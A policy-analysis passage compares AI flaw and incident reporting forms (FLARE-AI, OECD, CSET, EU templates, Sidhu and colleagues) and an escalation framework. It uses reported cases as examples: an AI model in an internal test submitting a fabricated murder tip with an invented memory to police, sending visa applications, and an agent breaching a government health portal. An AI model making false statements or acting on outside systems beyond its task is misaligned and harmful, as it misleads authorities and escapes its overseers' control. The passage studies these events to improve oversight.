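MedDRA has a paid staff, overseen by an international committee. Regulators, academics and healthcare providers use it free of charge, while companies pay according to their turnover. Companies cannot add terms, and many regulators require them to use the dictionary. These arrangements give the maintainer an income and the authority to settle arguments. For software flaws, the non-profit organisation MITRE provides the CVE numbers and FIRST maintains the scoring rules, called CVSS. People use CVSS in large part because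 it is customary, and one participant in the survey complained that clients ask for it even where it doesn't fit.

Version numbers let people read old records correctly. When one research group moved from MedDRA 5.0 to 6.1, 38 of the 436 lowest-level terms it used (9%) changed their preferred term, their organ class or both. An analyst who did not know the version could mistake these changes for a change in patients' health. A full CVSS result begins with its version, as in "CVSS:3.1", and then lists the answer to each question, so a reader who disagrees with the score can find which answer they dispute.

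Training seems to matter, though the evidence is thin. Two online sessions on the new COVID-19 terms reached more than 1,100 MedDRA users. Among the CVSS users, about 30% had never consulted the official documentation. Those who used it while scoring gave more correct answers, but years of experience made no difference. Attending an official course had no measurable effect either, but only 11 people had taken the current version's course, too few to tell whether it helps.

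### Where the comparison with AI is weaker

A flaw in ordinary software is usually in the code, so anyone with the same version can look for it. An AI agent may misbehave in three runs out of 400 and then behave well when an engineer tries to reproduce the problem. Drug safety is a better comparison for such failures, because a side effect may also appear in only a few patients. A report of a single bad run can be valuable even if nobody can reproduce the failure, provided somebody collects enough similar reports.

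A drug's name also identifies a more stable product than a model's name does. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a flaw, but most of the reporting systems surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. If a developer changes a model or its safeguards without changing the name, reports from before and after the change will appear to describe the same product. Drug reports have similar gaps. Sharma cites a French study in which 11.2% of reports to academic trial sponsors did not identify the product under test.

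Disputes about harm are more fundamental in AI. Two doctors may use different words for insomnia but will usually agree that it is unwelcome, whereas people disagree about whether a chatbot's political answer is harmful at all. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a flaw involves judging how AI should behave. A shared list of terms could record that judgement but would not make people agree with it.

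The last difficulty, competition, is the least specific to AI. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with rivals, even when the same attack might work on several models. Drug companies compete too, but regulators require them to report side effects. Anonymity would also protect frontier developers less, because there are so few of them that rivals could often guess whose model a report described.

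### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for conditions or behaviour that allow an AI system to violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. When a flaw affected several developers, the researcher who found it often had to fill in a separate form for each.

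The proposed tool, FLARE-AI, produces one machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several organisations. It accepts every kind of flaw, building on a 2025 paper also led by Longpre. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

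FLARE-AI's design borrows from software security, and its reports are meant to work with CVE and CWE. But it does not store reports centrally, so if two researchers independently find the same flaw, somebody still has to notice the match and give the flaw a common number. Forty-nine experts, including developers and security specialists, commented on the design, and security researchers tried prototypes on flaws they had already found. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

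Supporters of borrowing from older industries can point to healthcare, where Dixon and Frase (2024) conclude in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting without common rules led to missing incidents and data that nobody could compare. Aviation is a more hopeful example. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff add details to some events that others have already reported.

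In the same paper, Longpre and colleagues caution that few reporting systems both help people learn from failures and hold companies responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages candour. They add that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and that small developers may struggle to process reports designed for large ones.

These objections apply more to who receives a report, and when, than to giving each flaw a shared number. A number could go to the developer privately and become public once there is a fix. Shared numbers would work best for flaws that can be described precisely, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards of a named model version. For a vague tendency, such as going beyond the task in a small share of runs, people would first have to agree on which runs to group together. It would be safest to start by keeping the transcripts, as drug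 safety reports keep the patient's words, so that people can regroup them later.

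## Proposals for a common incident report

FLARE-AI is a form for reporting flaws, which may never have harmed anyone. Four other designs, from the OECD, Georgetown's CSET, the European Commission, and Sidhu and colleagues, are for reporting incidents. All four cover when an event happened, which AI system was involved, what caused it and who was harmed. But fields with similar names often hold different facts, and some of the facts investigators most need are optional.

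### Four designs, field by field

Ten of the 29 fields in the OECD's framework appeared in at least three of the four sources that Perset and colleagues used. The seven mandatory fields are the title, description, supporting material, reporter's details, severity, type of harm, and the link between the AI system and the incident. A report can therefore be complete without the date, the country, the AI system's name or the company that built it. This makes sense for a form that anyone can use, since an injured pedestrian may not know whose software was driving the car. But a regulator with two such reports might not be able to tell whether they describe the same event.

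*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out CSET's components for mandatory reporting. They draw on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity, and on twelve databases and documents about AI harm, none of which had all the components. The proposal separates near misses from hazards, which the OECD merges. Companies would have to report incidents and near misses, but reporting hazards would be voluntary. A self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction is given as an example of a near miss. The proposal also includes a field for the safeguards in place before the event. In the invented case of the supplier's accounts, the engineer could have used this field to record that the confirmation step was off.

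The European Commission has two templates because the AI Act has two reporting duties. It opened a consultation on a draft template for high-risk systems with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). That draft has five sections, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The template for general-purpose models followed on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) writes that incident monitoring under the Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible", but the fields themselves are not closely aligned.

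Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission's form has fields for an EU database number, a serial or batch number, and software and firmware versions. Their citation points to the general-purpose template, but these fields suit high-risk systems, so the table treats them as part of the high-risk draft.

| | OECD | CSET | European Commission | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence | First and last known incidents | High-risk: start, end and detection. General-purpose: start and end | Start, detection and end, each marked known, estimated or unknown |
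| System | Name, version, developer or deployer, level of autonomy | System card, model card, description of training data | High-risk: database, serial and version numbers. General-purpose: the model | Model name, version and intended use, with space for how it was set up |
| Cause | Six kinds of link between system and incident | Technical factors and other factors | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes later | Suspected factors, in words and as tick boxes |
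| Harm | Seven kinds, and severity from "hazard" to "disaster" | The same seven kinds, and seven severity factors | The resulting harm | Seven kinds, and the economic damage |
| People affected | Eight groups, such as children or workers | People and organisations, and whether they used the system | High-risk: mainly users. General-purpose: the victim or affected group | A description, with separate counts of users and non-users |
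| Required | Seven of 29 fields | The complete set, for companies | General-purpose: seven items at first, nine by the end | 17 starred fields |

CSET's approach to identifying the system produces the most documentation, but a model card describes how the developer tested a model, not how a hospital had set it up at the time of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues propose an optional field for the setup, including the system's autonomy and its connections to outside tools, although this is often what an investigator most needs to know.

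Their template also has no severity rating, which is probably an advantage. Even the trained reviewers in the MIT tracker's study agreed only weakly about severity, whereas numbers of people affected and sums of money are easier to check. But without a rating, officials have no quick way to pick out the urgent reports.

The suspected causes are starred, but the description of what the system did is not. This looks like an oversight, because a suspected cause means little without an account of the event.

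### One false tip, several dates

A real event shows what the date fields would hold. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

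Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model not to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal details, buy anything or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation.

Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its own report two days later. The date fields would look like this:

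| Form | Entry |
|---|---|
| OECD | First known occurrence: 18 July |
| CSET | First known incident: 18 July. Last known incident: 18 July |
| Commission, high-risk | Start: 18 July. Detection: late September. End: depends on the reader |
| Commission, general-purpose | Start: 18 July. End: depends on the reader |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Start: 18 July (known). Detection: late September (estimated). End: probably "unknown" |

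Only the forms with a detection date show that Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but none of the forms has a field for the date when the police found out. The reporting delay would be missing unless somebody wrote that date into the free text.

Another difficulty is that CSET defines its two dates as those of the first and last known *incidents*, so they depend on which events the reporter groups together. If Anthropic combined the tip with the visa applications that its model had sent in May and August, the record would run from May to August.

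A form with only a "date of incident" field would be even less reliable. An Anthropic engineer would probably enter 18 July. A police clerk might enter 7 October, the day the department learned that the tip came from a machine. A database editor who relied on ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) might enter 12 October, the date of the article. These entries would put the same event in different quarters of the year and could make a fix look like it had failed. Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by 9 October, so an analyst checking whether this worked would find a false tip dated three days later.

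"End date" has even more possible meanings:

| What "end" means | Entry | Time since 18 July |
|---|---|---|
| The model finished sending the tip | 18 July | None |
| Anthropic noticed the tip | Late September | About 10 weeks |
| The police learned where it came from | 7 October | 81 days |
| Anthropic had cut off live internet access in its tests | By 9 October | Up to 83 days |
| Anthropic confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour | Still open | Still open |

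Sidhu and colleagues noticed this problem in the Commission's form, where "end date" could mean the date of the fix or the date when the harm stopped. Their own template defines it as the date when the system returned to normal functioning. That works well for a hospital system that breaks down and then recovers, but it fits the Philadelphia tip poorly. The model had not broken down and might well have done the same thing the next day with the same instructions, so the most honest entry is "unknown". Separate fields for the last harmful act, the fix and the notice to those affected would remove the need to choose a single end date.

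### When an incident concerns more than one country

Somebody then has to decide who should act on a report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept those that recurred across AI rules and older systems for public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. Assessors work through the eight in order, and the incident forms could supply some of what they need:

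| Criterion | What assessors decide | Where a form might help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Whether AI was a causal factor, and how confident they are | The OECD's link between system and incident |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing rules exclude the event, as for some military uses | Sector (OECD, CSET) |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether AI helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone copied out a model's weights, or the developer lost control | The free description |
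| 4. Pattern | Whether recent incidents share its root cause, in which case they all count together | Suspected factors (Sidhu and colleagues) |
| 5. Harm | Whether a recognised kind of harm has occurred, and whether it is "severe" (level 4) or "catastrophic" (level 5) | Type of harm; severity (OECD) |
| 6. Spread | Whether containing it requires several countries | Country (OECD, CSET) |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others | Whether the harm can be put right (CSET) |
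| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly avoided incident reveals a weakness that others share | Type of event (CSET) |

Assessors *escalate* an incident if it meets criterion 3, or if the harm is at least severe and spreads across borders. They issue an *alert*, which means sharing information or offering support, if the incident is less severe but still matters to other countries, or if it is a revealing near miss. They *discard* everything else, which means only that no international response is necessary.

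Criterion 3 does not require harm to have happened. Gomez and colleagues modelled it on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. Criterion 4 comes from EU rules that require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

The Philadelphia tip would probably lead to an alert, because an AI model clearly caused it and no exclusion applies. Assessors might group it with the visa applications, since both came from tests with access to live websites. The harm was small and stayed in one country. But OpenAI and Google have also had agents reach outside systems during tests, so other developers could learn from it under criterion 8.

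Assessors probably could not reach that decision from a form. Sidhu and colleagues include no field for the country, and the OECD's is optional, so assessors might have to judge criterion 6 from whatever the reporter wrote in the description.

Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents and varied some details to see when the outcome would change. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored spying operation.

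The framework was less convincing for harm that builds up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people an hour. Any one of these images might not count as severe. Gomez and colleagues report that the case passed the severity test once they grouped the images, but that it never reached level 4 in any category under the scale's written descriptions. It scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining them. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have rested on the assessors' judgement, and another team could have decided differently.

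Some harm is ongoing, with no clear beginning or end to record. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If a constant level of harm triggered escalation, companies would be escalating all the time. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. That would first require shared categories. Anthropic has measured something similar, which it calls "disempowerment potential", but it counted interactions while OpenAI counted users, so the two rates cannot be compared or added together.

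### A form needs a recipient

OpenAI was a month late in notifying the Australian government of an agent's breach of the Medicare statistics portal, and Fischer and Presta report that it sent the notice to a general public inbox.

A better form would not have helped much. Even if OpenAI had completed all 29 of the OECD's fields, the person who opened the email might not have known what they meant or which colleague needed them. The people running the portal had to find out what the agent had seen and close the gap it had used, but they could not start until the message reached them, and it might never have done so. Philadelphia's police flagged Claude's tip as spam. This did no damage because the tip was false, but staff could easily do the same with a true warning from a company they had never dealt with.

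California's law and the EU's each name an office to receive reports, but neither office is responsible for warning an Australian health agency. Under the criteria Gomez and colleagues propose, the breach would probably deserve at least an alert because the developer and the victim were in different countries, but Australia would still need someone to receive it.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a single US reporting hub, probably at NIST, for companies, researchers and the public. Foreign governments would then have one US counterpart, and American companies would know where to report domestic incidents. For incidents abroad, companies would also need a list of the equivalent offices in other countries.

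Sidhu and colleagues assume that whoever receives a report will give it a number, so that later reports can refer to it. The number would also confirm receipt, so a developer that had heard nothing after a day would know to try another address. None of this would have prevented the month's delay, unless OpenAI spent part of that month looking for the right person to tell.

### Coded fields and free text

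A list of categories can only include failures its authors thought of. Sidhu and colleagues' list of intended uses covers facial recognition, hiring, conversation and several others, but has no option for an agent that carries out tasks on websites, so Anthropic's test would go under "other". An official who counted only the ticked boxes could miss a new kind of failure while it was recorded under "other".

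The usual answer is to add free text, much as drug safety reports keep the patient's own words. Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection* compares reporting forms from US finance and finds that free text is messier to analyse but better at catching new problems. Sidhu and colleagues also want reports made available in a machine-readable format so that researchers can apply more detailed categories later.

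Free-text questions with little guidance can produce answers that tell the reader almost nothing. The template therefore directs reporters to describe what the system visibly did and to leave causes for a later field. "The model submitted a tip about a man it could not have seen" is a more useful entry than "The model hallucinated a memory", which mixes the event with a theory about it. With this guidance, there is a strong case for including both coded fields and free text, and the main drawback is the time needed to read the reports.

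### Long forms and legal risk

Dixon and Frase accept that each extra field makes a busy person less likely to finish a report, and argue that practical categories gather more data than sophisticated ones. Yet their full set of fields includes seven severity factors, three kinds of technical document and an ethical impact assessment. They would require all of this from companies and give the public a shorter form. This division is fair because developers already have most of the information and the public has little of it.

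Asking for names can also discourage reports, because a worried employee might prefer to say nothing. The OECD requires information about the person reporting, and Sidhu and colleagues mark the first name and surname with an asterisk. Dixon and Frase allow anonymous reports, though these are harder to follow up.

A company's greater fear is that an honest report will become evidence against it. The EU has given an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In its analysis, act legal compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold. The assurance also covers only the act of filing, so officials may still be able to use the facts in the report.

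GovAI suggests safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. International aviation rules offer a precedent by requiring investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. The Federation of American Scientists would instead rely on confidentiality, letting only government agencies see sensitive details of a system.

A safe harbour should not excuse careless testing, and complete secrecy would keep other developers from learning anything from the incident. A sensible scheme might prevent regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them obtain the logs by other means. It might also withdraw the protection if the report was late or misleading.

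The affected organisation should probably decide whether to reveal its own name. Anthropic named none of those involved in its October report, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves publicly on the same day.

### Reporting in stages

The first person to report an incident seldom knows its cause. The OECD's framework nevertheless requires reporters to state how the AI system is linked to the incident, and the options do not include "unknown". A reporter who is unsure has to guess or explain the problem under "other".

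The Commission's template for general-purpose models spreads the work over several reports. The first covers seven items:

- the start and end dates;
- the harm and the victims;
- the chain of events;
- the model;
- the available evidence;
- the provider's response;
- any action the provider recommends to the authorities.

The root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses, can come later. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Providers can group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. They must keep their documents for at least five years.

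Staged reports are only useful if readers can tell them apart. act legal says one would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Sidhu and colleagues put that field first and link the reports with a shared number.

The deadline for the final report also depends on what "resolved" means. The Philadelphia tip almost certainly falls below the EU's threshold for mandatory reporting, but its dates illustrate the problem. If the event was resolved on 18 July, when the model sent the tip, a final report would have been due on 16 September, before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. If it was resolved when the police found out, the deadline would have been 6 December. If it is resolved only when Anthropic trusts its monitoring again, there is no deadline yet.

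Databases would also have to link the later reports to the original incident. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it might well record a root cause analysis published two months later as a new incident.

Even a good series of reports relies on the company to investigate itself. Dixon and Frase therefore recommend that an independent agency investigate significant incidents, as a US agency already does for transport accidents. Investigators could also look for earlier cases that nobody had noticed or reported.

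On balance, staged reporting is a convincing answer to the problem of unknown causes, and adding the options "known", "estimated" and "unknown" to each uncertain field takes little work. A company can then meet a short deadline without inventing an explanation, and readers can see which parts of the record to check later.

### What anyone has tried

The Commission's template for general-purpose models is the only one of these designs in official use. OpenAI has filed at least one serious incident report with the AI Office, but little about it is public beyond a spokesperson's confirmation, so outsiders cannot judge how well the template worked. The template for high-risk systems will matter only when the reporting duty takes effect, in December 2027 at the earliest.

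The OECD planned to test its framework by letting people submit incidents to its monitor, and encouraged national authorities to try it themselves. No results from such a test appear to be public. CSET's components helped to shape the template by Sidhu and colleagues. No government appears to have adopted the components, the template or the escalation framework, which only its designers have tested. Safe harbours for AI incident reports are also still only proposals.

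A first trial could be inexpensive. Organisers could give 20 people from developers, hospitals and regulators the public accounts of the Philadelphia tip and ask each person to complete all the forms alone. If the participants entered five different end dates, the organisers would know to fix the definition of "end date" before anyone had to use the form in an emergency.
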